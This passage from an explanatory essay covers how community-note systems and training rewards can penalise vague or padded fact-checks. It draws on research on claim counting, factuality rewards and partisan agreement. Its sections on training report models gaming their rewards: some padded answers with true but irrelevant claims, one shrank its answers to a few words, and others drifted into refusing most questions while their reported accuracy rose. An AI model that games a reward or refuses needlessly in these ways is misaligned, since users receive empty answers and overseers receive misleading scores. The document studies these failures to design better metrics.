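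The R Street Institute also proposes a measure of quality, the share of notes rated helpful among those that received a final verdict either way. On this measure AI notes score 88.8% and human notes 68.5%. The measure usefully excludes notes that too few people rated, but the verdicts come from the same raters, so it cannot show whether those raters approve of empty notes. The researchers did not assess the notes' content independently or match AI notes with human notes on the same posts, as a separate trial of AI note writers did. They add that some notes may still receive a verdict, and that they could not determine who operates the AI accounts, which models power them, or whether raters treat a note differently when they recognise it as machine-written.

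The study is more useful for understanding "note not needed". Raters ticked it 277,282 times on AI notes, about 16% of all ratings those notes received. The rejected notes described in the study seldom lacked facts. One correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. Another correctly said that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Both notes were specific and checkable, but they answered claims that the posts had not really made.

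Treating "note not needed" as a sign of vagueness would therefore penalise many informative notes. The tag also gives a post's supporters an easy way to object to a correction without disputing it. X's decision to exempt the tag from the raised threshold makes sense for both reasons. The tag is still useful for teaching writers, human or AI, when to leave a post alone.

### Reasons without definitions

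X does not define its tags, so a rater has to guess whether a note that corrects a figure "addresses the claim", "provides important context" or both. Xing and colleagues built a dataset to find out how much the missing definitions affect programs that try to predict the tags.

The researchers collected notes from January 2021 to December 2024 and ran X's published algorithm to obtain each note's status and reasons. After they removed notes that still needed ratings, 104,966 posts remained, 58,569 of them in English. Given a post and its note, a program had to predict whether raters had found the note helpful, and for which reasons. They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a program finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones.

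Models trained on the data predicted the verdict well, with F1 scores from 0.87 to 0.92 on English notes, but none exceeded 0.67 on the reasons. The researchers then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, 40 examples for each reason and had it draft a definition. A search program called PromptAgent repeatedly revised the drafts to improve the predictions. The researchers tested two small language models that had no training on the notes, running the task without definitions, with the drafts and with the revised versions.

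| Model and task | No definitions | Draft definitions | Revised definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, verdict | 0.636 | 0.783 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasons | 0.126 | 0.304 | 0.344 |
| Mistral 7B, verdict | 0.761 | 0.776 | 0.786 |
| Mistral 7B, reasons | 0.135 | 0.257 | 0.324 |

Definitions more than doubled the scores for reasons, though those scores started very low. The gains were much smaller for models already trained on thousands of notes. DeBERTa-large, the best of these on English reasons, rose from 0.665 to 0.677, and its score for the verdict did not change. Presumably, the trained models had already learned most of the definitions' content from examples.

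The revised instructions may offer a useful definition. In them, "missing key points" applies only to notes that fail to address the core issue, however detailed their other information is. That definition fits the padded crime note, with its 14 stations and founding date, better than anything on X's form does.

Xing and colleagues tested the definitions only on programs, and only in English, so their results don't show that definitions make human raters more consistent. The programs were also learning to copy raters' habits. If raters mark bland notes as "addresses the claim", a more accurate program will repeat that error more reliably. A platform could test this by showing the definitions to half its raters and checking whether those raters agree more often than the rest on which notes miss the point.

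### Whether a tick reflects content or approval

The strongest reason to doubt the tags is that raters fill in their verdict before their reasons. Those who choose "helpful" then look for reasons to praise the note, and "addresses the claim" is an easy one to pick. They may tick it because they liked the note, without checking what it answers. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general impression influences judgements of particular qualities.

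Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), a page that reproduces a single rating from X's public data, records an extreme case. The note consisted of "NNN", contributors' shorthand for "no note needed", and a link to X's own page of example notes. A rater called it helpful and ticked both "addresses the claim" and "good sources", even though the note contained no fact about the post and its source was a guide to writing notes. Another rater, also in the Birdwatch Archive, called the same note helpful and ticked neither tag. Two ratings cannot establish how common this is, but they show that raters can tick a tag to express agreement with a note's conclusion, here that the post should be left alone, and that raters who agree on the verdict can use the tags differently.

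The definitions GPT-4o drafted suggest a broader overlap. Its definition of "clear" hardly mentions clarity. It describes correcting claims with credible evidence and accurate context, which is nearly the same as its definition of "addresses the claim". The model had only examples to go by, so the notes raters called clear must have looked much like the notes they said answered the post. DeBERTa-large also kept confusing these two tags and "provides important context" with one another.

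Part of that confusion could come from X's software, which keeps only the two leading reasons for each note. If raters strongly support a note for four reasons, two of them are missing from the labels, and a program has little chance of guessing which. The individual ratings in X's public files would be better evidence. To check whether "addresses the claim" adds anything to the verdict, an analyst could take notes with the same share of helpful verdicts and test whether the tag is still more common on those that contain the missing fact.

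One result suggests that "missing key points" reflects content. Xing and colleagues tested their models, which had been trained only on notes, on a different task, deciding whether a piece of evidence contained enough information to judge a claim. The models recognised insufficient evidence with F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.81, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 for models trained on the new task. The reason they predicted most often was "missing key points". Since nobody on X had rated this evidence, partisan approval cannot explain the result directly. The models must have learned some features of incomplete text from the tags or the verdicts. The wide range of scores is a reason for caution, though, and a model that detects a missing fact in an evidence passage may still miss the evasions of a practised note writer.

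Because the tags are optional, a blank is also ambiguous. Suppose that 80 of 100 raters call a note helpful and 40 of them tick "addresses the claim". The other 40 may think that the note avoids the claim, or they may have skipped the list. Anywhere from 40% to 80% of all raters could therefore believe that the note addresses the claim, even before counting those who disliked it. We could not tell whether such a note should pass a 60% threshold. The threshold would partly measure how diligently raters fill in forms, so it would reject good notes on topics that attract hurried raters.

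### A question that every rater must answer

The rating form could require raters to answer "Does this note give you the fact you need to judge the post?" with yes, partly or no. Requiring an answer removes the ambiguity of a blank. Asking the question before the overall verdict should also weaken the halo effect, because raters would have to look for the fact before deciding whether they like the note.

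Asking raters whether the claim is true or false would suit the crime post but not a genuine photograph with a misleading date. Asking whether the note is relevant would let the padded note through. Asking whether the note answers the claim is better, but it works less well when the evidence is unsettled. A note reporting that two good studies disagree may be the most honest answer available, yet some raters will mark it "no" because it leaves them undecided. The instructions would have to state that an account of what is known, with its sources, counts as an answer.

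The designer can then score the answers the same way as the verdicts, using either the lowest share of "yes" among the groups or X's formula. A high score would mean that people who usually disagree with each other think the note answers the post. The diligence model measures the same kind of agreement, but about a note's faults rather than its content.

Imagine that the four notes on the crime post receive these answers:

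| Note | "Yes" on one side | "Yes" on the other side | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| Specific | 84% | 71% | 71% |
| Accurate but one-sided | 86% | 48% | 48% |
| Padded | 31% | 27% | 27% |

A gate at 60% would keep only the specific note, which no threshold on the overall verdict could do. However, the invented figures favor the method. They depend on raters noticing that the padded note omits the earlier figure, and on few people answering "no" to the specific note out of loyalty to the post. The one-sided note shows how loyalty can distort the answers. It correctly states the rise of 8%, so everyone should answer "yes", but because it attacks a party, many of that party's supporters answer "no". This error does no harm here, because the agreement score rejects the note anyway. On a topic where one camp resents any correction, the same reaction would block specific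 notes.

Answering a second question also takes more of raters' already limited time. The R Street Institute assumes a minute and a half per rating, and more than two thirds of both AI and human notes were still waiting for enough ratings. If the extra question drives some raters away, more good notes will be left waiting. A platform could limit this by asking the question only about notes that are close to publication, because the answer makes no difference to a note that raters have already rejected.

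No platform is known to have published a trial comparing the same rating process with and without a question on whether the note answers the claim. The evidence from X concerns optional tags. The rule most relevant to vagueness, the raised threshold, depends on several kinds of complaint at once, so a change in the quality of published notes after X introduced it would not show how much the "missing key points" tag had contributed.

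A proper trial would randomly assign whole notes to the old or the new form, because all the ratings of a note feed into one score. Readers who don't know which form a note received, or how it scored, would judge whether it contains the fact that answers the post. The question works if, under the new form, the platform publishes a larger share of the notes that contain the fact and a smaller share of those that don't. The platform would also need to compare the number of completed ratings and the time to publication under each form, in case the published notes improve but there are far fewer of them.

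Outsiders can do part of this work on X, because X's *Open-source code* lets anyone reproduce note scores, statuses and explanation tags from the public data, although Xing and colleagues used a 64-core machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. An auditor could require "addresses the claim" as one of the two explanation tags, rerun the scoring and read the notes that drop out. If most of them are empty, X could adopt the rule with little risk. But the rerun would use ratings made when the tag wasn't required. Once contributors knew that a note needed the tag, the note's supporters would have a reason to tick it every time.

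## Penalising text that makes few checkable claims

Raters who support a note can tick "addresses the claim" even if the note contains few facts. To avoid relying on these ticks, a designer can have a program count the facts in a text and lower the score if there are few. Researchers first built such programs to measure the accuracy of language models' long answers. Developers have since used them to calculate training rewards, so most of the evidence comes from model training and very little from notes.

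### From text to score

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, is typical of these programs. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, outline how it works. A language model takes the text through these steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Rewrite any claim that makes sense only in context. "That is a rise of 8%" becomes "Recorded violent offences in the city rose by 8%".
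3. Discard claims that do not bear on the question.
4. Search the web for each remaining claim and label it supported or unsupported.

Wei and colleagues then combined accuracy and quantity in one number, F1@K. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as follows:

> precision P = supported claims / (supported + unsupported claims)
>
> recall R = the smaller of (supported claims / K) and 1
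>
> F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if no claim is supported

K is the number of supported claims that a reader would want. Supported claims beyond K don't raise recall (R), but unsupported ones still lower precision (P). The last line gives a result close to the lower of P and R, so a text that makes very few claims scores low even if all of them are supported.

Scoring text on precision alone would reward brevity. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with FAITH, a method that relies on short question-and-answer data, and then asked it for biographies. The average biography shrank from 274 words to three. Precision rose slightly, from 0.35 to 0.37, but F1@20 fell from 0.37 to 0.04.

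### The four crime notes

With K = 5, the notes on the crime post might score as follows:

| Note | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Specific | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Accurate but one-sided | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Padded | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Padded, relevant claims only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

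Every statement in the notes is true, so the two unsupported claims are the program's mistakes. From the specific note, the program extracts the two yearly figures, their source, the 8% rise and the claim that this is not a doubling. It also infers from "not a doubling" that somebody reported a doubling, which is not on the police page. It misreads the second sentence of the padded note and extracts the claim that the 14 stations date from 1921.

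The specific note now scores far above the vague one, although the vague one had the higher agreement score. The one-sided note ranks first because the formula has no term for slant, so the agreement score is still needed to filter it out.

The third step, the relevance check, lowers the padded note's score from 0.80 to that of the vague note. The check in this example is lenient and keeps any claim about the crime figures or the post itself. A stricter check would also discard the two claims about the party, which would lower the one-sided note's score to 0.75. It might also leave the vague note with no claims.

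VeriScore, a widely used successor to SAFE, leaves out the relevance check. According to Amatya and colleagues, its developers argued that SAFE's check also removed many verifiable claims. They may have been right. When Amatya and colleagues checked their own relevance filter by hand, 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. A designer therefore has to choose between a count that rewards padding and a filter that sometimes removes relevant claims.

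### Rewarding detail in training

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, made the claim count part of the training reward. They had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write several answers to each question and trained it towards those with the highest reward. They saw two problems with rewarding precision alone. A model can state one correct fact much more easily than fifty, though either answer would have perfect precision. A model that recited the same accurate encyclopaedia article in reply to every question would also score well. Something similar happened in an early experiment when the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that details were not readily available, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

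Their reward therefore has terms for accuracy, detail and relevance:

> reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if another language model judges the answer better than a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. λ sets how much detail counts, and μ sets how much relevance counts. The table gives average results on six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

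| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The third row has the best precision in the table and the worst win rate. Without a relevance term, the model raised both accuracy and detail by adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Chen and colleagues chose the fourth row as their main model, although it has no separate detail term. That model's precision was 23.1 points above the original model's, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims.

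Answers became more detailed even though detail had no weight, and Amatya and colleagues point to the accuracy term as an explanation. The "+ 1" in its denominator prevents division by zero, but it also rewards longer answers, because one supported claim out of one earns 1/2 while nine out of nine earn 9/10. The table therefore shows what happens without a relevance term when detail is still rewarded indirectly.

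Li and colleagues come closer to testing that. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with three different rewards and asked it questions based on Wikipedia articles:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.532 | 0.503 | 0.494 |
| Accuracy | 0.647 | 0.472 | 0.510 |
| Accuracy and number of claims | 0.568 | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Checklist and accuracy | 0.597 | 0.663 | 0.651 |

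When rewarded for accuracy alone, the model made fewer mistakes but also left out more. Adding the claim count to the reward reversed this but lowered precision somewhat. The last row shows the researchers' own method. For each question, they sampled eight answers from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and removed duplicates and unimportant facts, which left a checklist of about 11 facts. Part of the model's reward then depended on how much of the checklist it covered. A separate program scored the truthfulness of its claims, and a length penalty discouraged long answers.

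A checklist discourages padding better than a count does, because a fact that isn't on the list doesn't raise recall and a repeated fact counts only once. For the crime post, the list would contain the two yearly figures and the size of the rise, and the padded note would cover one of the three. However, the truthfulness score is an average over all claims, so a model could still raise it by adding safe remarks. Li and colleagues' lists also contain only facts that the original model could already produce. For notes on recent events, somebody would have to build each list from other sources.

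Another experiment, in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), began with a model that had learned to avoid errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. The researchers first rewarded it whenever a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, but this barely changed the number of claims it made. They then based the reward on the number of claims in its answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. The number of claims rose, but making more claims still conflicted with accuracy.

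All these results depend on automatic judges. Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation because checking one long answer costs about $4. The only independent reproduction, by Amatya and colleagues, is discouraging but inconclusive. It used about a tenth of Chen and colleagues' training and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general questions, while the number of supported claims fell slightly on both. Amatya and colleagues say this does not settle how the full training would turn out.

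Their analysis of the reward is more useful to someone designing one. About 36% of the model's biographies contained true claims that did not answer the request, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. In a first run without the relevance term, a prompt asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez. The model generated a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by an explanation of what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 out of 1 for accuracy. The relevance term would hardly have helped, because it adds at most 0.1. If the model had stopped after the disclaimer, the response would have contained no checkable claims and scored at most 0.1 in total.

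### Penalising hedges and needless refusals

A designer can also penalise evasive wording directly. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to write image captions, multiplies the reward by

> exp(−c × hedges beyond the free allowance)

The program counts hedges from a fixed list of words and phrases such as "possibly", "seems" and "roughly". The number allowed grows with the caption's length, so that occasional honest uncertainty is not penalised. If c were 0.1, three hedges over the allowance would reduce the reward by about 26%.

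This penalty takes little compute but addresses only one form of vagueness. The vague crime note doesn't contain "possibly" or "roughly", and it firmly states that statistics are complex. But the list includes "about" and "approximately", so an honest "about 8%" uses up part of a note's allowance. A model could also learn to drop the hedge and keep the guess. In a fact-check, an unhedged guess is worse than a hedged one, so the penalty needs to be paired with an accuracy check.

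Refusing to answer is a harder case, since a refusal is sometimes right. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions about things that do not exist, where the only good answer is to decline. F1@K would give that answer zero. *TruthRL* (2025) instead ranks refusals below correct answers but above wrong ones. Training compares several answers to the same question. If at least one is correct, a refusal scores lower than the correct answer, and in those cases refusals became rarer during training. If all the other answers are wrong, the refusal scores highest, and in those cases refusals became more common.

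Early in training, a model gets many questions wrong. *KARL* (2026) describes a resulting "abstention trap", in which so many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals that the model learns to refuse before it has learned to answer. Once every answer in a group is a refusal, they all receive the same reward, so the model can't learn from that group. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent this by varying the reward for a refusal according to the stage of training and how often an earlier version of the model answered the question correctly.

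The size of the rewards also affects how often a model refuses to answer. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for attempting an answer is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. The released model refused 93.0% of 500 difficult questions, compared with 10.2% for the model it was trained from, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. But its reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, because the calculation leaves out refusals. As with GopherCite, the accuracy figure means little without the share of questions attempted.

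Proposing no note is an AI note writer's equivalent of a refusal, and the many "note not needed" ratings show that it is often the right choice. The designer can give that choice a small fixed reward and still penalise an empty note. Without that reward, the writer may produce vague notes because it has no better way to decline.

### Ways to inflate the count

Padding is one way to make a text look informative. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two language models to write biographies full of trivial or repeated claims. They scored the biographies with FActScore, an earlier program that measures only precision, and then added a filter, also called CORE.

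| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, easily beat the normal biographies by writing things like "he is a person". CORE first compares each claim with a list of truisms for the subject and gives more weight to claims that do not follow from the truisms. It then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight, considering only sets in which no claim follows from another. If a text says that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, the separate claim that he was a pilot adds nothing.

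If the list included a truism such as "statistics can be hard to interpret", CORE would probably remove the vague crime note's only claim. It would keep the claim about the 14 police stations, which is irrelevant but surprising. To filter out irrelevant claims, Jiang and colleagues suggest multiplying each claim's weight by a yes-or-no verdict on relevance. CORE also needs to be paired with a recall term, since a text with one good claim can still score 100%.

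Splitting one fact into several claims has a similar effect to repeating it, and the program may do this on its own. It counts five supported claims in the specific crime note, where a reader would see two figures and a comparison. If it counted three claims, all supported, the note would score 0.75 instead of 0.91. In one biography, Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore had counted "was a community leader" twice because the second version contained a typo.

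Written counting rules can reduce the inconsistency. *Satyrn* (2024), which generates reports from data, has a rubric under which a range usually counts as one claim, each item in a list counts separately, and linking text does not count. A designer would have to adapt this rubric because it also counts statements about what kind of information the report contains, and an empty note could be made of such statements.

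Even with clear rules, the splitter and the checker make mistakes. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers also reviewed 300 extracted claims and agreed that 24 were not claims. Where they agreed on whether a claim was supported, the program was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it mostly erred by rejecting true claims for which it found no evidence. The choice of evidence also affected the scores. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers.

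Such errors partly cancel out in an answer with 25 claims, but a note may contain only three. Notes also often concern events so recent that few pages cover them. A designer can run the splitter several times and average the scores, and can treat "no evidence found" differently from "contradicted by the evidence". A person should review notes that narrowly fail.

#### Short answers that are complete

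The formula is least fair to a short note that contains everything necessary. "Police recorded 400 violent offences the year before and 432 last year" fully answers the crime post. With two supported claims and K = 5, it scores 0.57, compared with the padded note's score of 0.80 before the relevance check. A note that correctly states that a photograph is three years old would score even lower.

The problem is that K has no natural value. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets it to the median number of claims among all the models' answers in a subject area, so adding a few wordy models to the comparison lowers a concise model's score. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with different values of K, the untrained model's score fell from 0.44 at K = 5 to 0.33 at K = 29. Chen and colleagues consider K "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead.

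*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) avoids the problem in the special case where the input lists the claims that the text must contain, so K is the length of the list. A note system could similarly work out how many facts a post's claim calls for and set K to that number. With K = 2, the short crime note scores 1.00, but the vague note's score also rises, from 0.33 to 0.67, unless the relevance check removes its claim. The system therefore relies more on that check when K is lower.

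### Claim counts in note systems

No note system is known to have penalised notes for making few claims, and no published training run is known to have combined such a penalty with a reward for cross-group agreement. X ranks notes using ratings and tags, and its automated check of AI-written notes separates claims from opinions but does not count the claims. Meta's and TikTok's algorithms are private, so outsiders cannot rule out a penalty in them. The training methods described here use automatic judges rather than raters from opposed groups.

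Chen and colleagues' results may not carry over to notes, because their trained models averaged about 30 to 44 supported claims per answer and a note on X has room for only a few. It is also unclear how raters would react to added claims. If these make raters less likely to approve a note, a model rewarded for both detail and agreement may settle on facts that nobody disputes because nobody cares about them. A developer could test this by training one AI note writer on agreement alone and another on agreement plus relevant claims, then having both write notes on the same posts. Raters and independent readers would judge these notes as in the trial of a new rating form.

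## Seeking agreement on facts instead of conclusions

Each claim that a writer adds to a note may lose the approval of some raters, but some claims lose far more than others. In the one-sided crime note, the police figures reduced approval only slightly, while the remark about the budget vote reduced it a great deal. A designer can protect the useful detail by asking raters to judge only whether the stated facts are right, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions about the post.

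### Separating the statements on crime

Suppose a contributor wants to make four statements in reply to the post about violent crime doubling. In this invented vote, "critics" are raters who usually disagree with the post's author, and "supporters" are raters who usually agree.

| Statement | Kind | Critics who accept it | Supporters who accept it | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Police recorded 432 offences, against 400 the year before." | Fact | 88% | 79% | 79% |
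| "That is a rise of 8%, not a doubling." | Arithmetic from the facts | 86% | 72% | 72% |
| "The post is a lie." | Verdict on the author | 74% | 21% | 21% |
| "The mayor failed." | Political judgement | 18% | 71% | 18% |

Anyone can check the top row against the police record and the second row with a calculator. But the figures 432 and 400 don't establish that the post is a lie or that the mayor is to blame. To call the post a lie, a rater must also believe that its author knew the real figures. To blame the mayor, a rater needs a view on what caused the rise and what a mayor could have done about it.

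Suppose the contributor puts all four statements in one note, and raters approve a note only if they accept everything in it. Then at most 18% of critics and 21% of supporters can approve it. The note fails because of the statements in the two lower rows, although most people on both sides accept those in the upper two.

The website *AI Note Writer*, which publishes the drafts of one note-writing program, has a note on British defence spending that omits the lower rows. It explains that £270 billion is roughly the total planned budget for four years, not the increase, and that annual spending should rise from £62.2 billion to £73.5 billion. It leaves readers to decide whether somebody meant to deceive them.

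A platform can attempt this separation in two ways. It can discourage writers from including opinions and let raters judge the whole note as before, which adds no work for raters. Or it can have raters vote on each claim separately and apply lowest-group approval, or X's formula, to those votes. That would let the correct half of the one-sided crime note pass, but it takes more of the raters' time. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that a note on X effectively needs ten ratings before it can be published, and that 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict have fewer. With three claims per note, ten raters would have to make thirty judgements.

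### What X does about opinions

X already collects part of the verdict separately from the note's text. Its submission form for AI note writers has a field for classifying the post as potentially misleading or not, so the text can be purely factual. According to the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2025), X also used to ask volunteers whether many people would believe a post and how much harm it could do, but removed those questions in 2024.

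However, X displays only notes that classify a post as misleading, so readers who know this will see any visible note as a judgment against the post, however neutral its wording. The post's supporters may therefore reject a note even if they accept every sentence in it.

X relies mostly on raters to police opinion, and they can tick "opinion or speculation" as a fault in a note. For AI note writers, it adds an automated check by a model called ClaimOpinion. According to X's *Evaluate Community Notes*, a developer sends the text of a note and the identifier of the post, and receives a single score. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, explain that the score predicts whether people will find the note helpful for addressing the post's claims without adding opinion. The team built the model by further training DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to predict rating tags and note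 outcomes.

A low score does not appear to block a note. X presents the check as something developers "can" use before submitting, and its documentation gives no pass mark. The cut-offs apply when a new AI writer seeks permission to publish, and they cover its 50 most recent notes together:

- At least 30% must score above the level that separates the lowest-scoring fifth of published notes from the rest.
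- No more than 30% may score below the level that separates the lowest-scoring twentieth from the rest.

These conditions are lenient. A program can qualify with 15 notes above the higher level, 20 between the two levels and 15 that score worse than 95% of published notes. Miller and colleagues report that five of the 65 accounts that began the process failed this check, and 13 never submitted the 50 notes. After admission, a program's daily allowance depends on how raters receive its notes, not on its ClaimOpinion scores.

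The check is also a weak guard against vagueness. It gives one score for two qualities, so a developer cannot tell whether a draft scored badly because it was opinionated or because it missed the point. The model also reproduces any tolerance X's raters have for bland notes. The cut-offs are relative to published notes, so if those notes become vaguer, the standard could fall without anyone intending it.

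Neutral wording and completeness seem to be separate qualities. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran the check on their AI writer's drafts and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. In ratings that were less than fully favourable, raters marked AI notes as opinion or speculation 22.4% of the time and human notes 26.7% of the time. But they marked AI and human notes as missing key points about equally often (38.4% and 39.0%). The comparison does not isolate the effect of the check, because the whole writing process differed.

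### Voting claim by claim

No note system is known to measure agreement between opposed groups on each claim separately, though several have some of the necessary parts. Konya and colleagues' participants voted on single statements, but these were positions rather than facts. X gives established AI note writers live counts of ratings and tags, divided into three groups by the raters' viewpoints. A developer can see that people on both sides marked a note "incorrect", but not which sentence they meant.

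The research prototype *GitSearch* (2026) scores a note's facts separately from its helpfulness. A language model gives the scores, from 1 to 5, by comparing the note with a human-written one, so opposed groups play no direct part. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes X's collaborative notes, which a language model drafts and contributors rate. These ratings, too, apply to the whole text rather than to its separate claims.

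A platform could combine these parts by having a program split each note into a list of claims and showing raters the list. Raters would need a "can't tell" option, because few will know the police figures, and those who don't are likely to answer along party lines if forced to choose.

### Whether opponents can agree on facts

The method depends on people accepting a fact even when they dislike what others infer from it. Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues (2007), in *Same facts, different interpretations*, tested this during the Iraq war by surveying the same people repeatedly. As conditions in Iraq changed, most respondents in every partisan group held similar and fairly accurate beliefs about the facts but differed over what the facts meant. For example, people could agree on roughly how many American soldiers had died and disagree on whether that was a large number. These interpretations,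 rather than the factual beliefs, shaped opinions of how the government was handling the war.

The best-informed respondents were also the best at interpreting facts to support views they already held. Volunteers in a note system probably follow the news more closely than most people, so they may quickly see which side a fact helps and vote accordingly.

Other evidence from the same war is less encouraging, and suggests that people can agree on facts and still disagree on conclusions. Americans who backed President Bush were much more likely than his critics to think that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction when the war began. But The Monkey Cage's *Partisan Identity and Foreign Policy* (2010) quotes the political scientist Gary Jacobson's finding that Republicans who did not believe in the weapons still supported the war more than Democrats did.

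Some apparent disagreement about facts may be insincere. In the United States, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under President Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under President Reagan. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues asked whether people believe such answers or give them to show support for their party. In two experiments, they offered some participants small payments for correct answers, and they also tested paying people to admit that they did not know. Paying for correct answers alone cut the gap between the parties by more than half, and paying for both correct answers and "don't know" cut it by about 80%.

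Many respondents took the money for answering "don't know", so the larger reduction reflects some shared ignorance and doesn't mean that the two sides knew the same facts. This is a reason for designers to offer raters a "don't know" option and to leave those answers out when counting agreement.

In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) challenge the optimistic reading. They also paid for correct answers, but let participants look up information first. Payment narrowed the gap between parties only modestly, and people kept choosing sources that suited their party. They conclude that much of the disagreement is sincere. Their setting is closer to a note system, where raters can open a link or search for another page, so a designer should probably expect smaller reductions than those in Bullock and colleagues' experiments.

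X's raters have an incentive to predict what others will accept, because doing so raises their rating score. On a contested fact, that may not be the same as being right.

Experiments on fact-checks are closer to the situation of someone reading a note. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments run during the 2016 American presidential campaign. One concerned Donald Trump's convention speech, in which he said crime was rising. Some participants read a correction based on FBI statistics, and others did not. The other experiment used a claim from a televised debate. Corrections made people's factual beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how favourably they viewed him.

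In *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics* (2020), Barrera, Guriev and colleagues report much the same result from France. They showed 2,480 voters misleading statements about refugees by the presidential candidate Marine Le Pen, official figures on the same subject, both or neither. The official figures improved voters' knowledge but did not reduce support for Le Pen.

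These results suggest that a supporter can accept a correction without abandoning the candidate. That is good news for agreement between groups, though it may disappoint someone who hopes that fact-checks will change votes. But the participants answered survey questions in private. Raters who decide whether a correction should appear in public under their own side's post have a stronger motive to reject a true statement.

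### Joint statements by opposing experts

In civil cases in England and Wales, each party may call its own expert witness, and the two often disagree. Rule 35.12 of the Civil Procedure Rules allows the court to order the experts to discuss the issues and try to reach an agreed opinion. The court can then require a joint statement of where they agree, where they disagree and, in summary, why they disagree.

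Several details matter for designing a note system. The court may specify the issues, so the experts cannot fill the statement with uncontroversial points. They must report disputes as well as agreements, so they cannot present a short list of agreed points as a full answer. What they say in the discussion stays out of the trial unless the parties consent, so an expert can concede a point more freely. Finally, the judge rather than the experts decides the case.

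A note on the crime post could borrow this form: "Police recorded 432 violent offences last year, up 8% from 400 the year before. Whether unreported crime rose faster is disputed." The post's claim replaces the issues a court would set, and the reader replaces the judge. The note's second sentence is informative only if there is a real dispute about unreported crime. Otherwise it makes a clear correction look doubtful.

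Evaluations of the court procedure are limited, and most concern a related practice in which opposing experts give evidence together, usually working through the disagreements in their joint statement. Hazel Genn's interim report on a pilot in Manchester (2012) found that judges and lawyers were broadly positive about this practice, but it covered few cases and relied heavily on participants' impressions. It cannot show whether joint statements lead to more accurate judgments.

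The procedure is also open to partisan pressure. In *BDW Trading v Integral Geotechnique* (2018), the judge criticised an expert who had let one party's solicitors comment on a draft of the joint statement. A note system has less protection because its raters owe no duty to a court, nobody cross-examines them, and organisers can tell thousands of them how to vote.

### Problems with agreed facts

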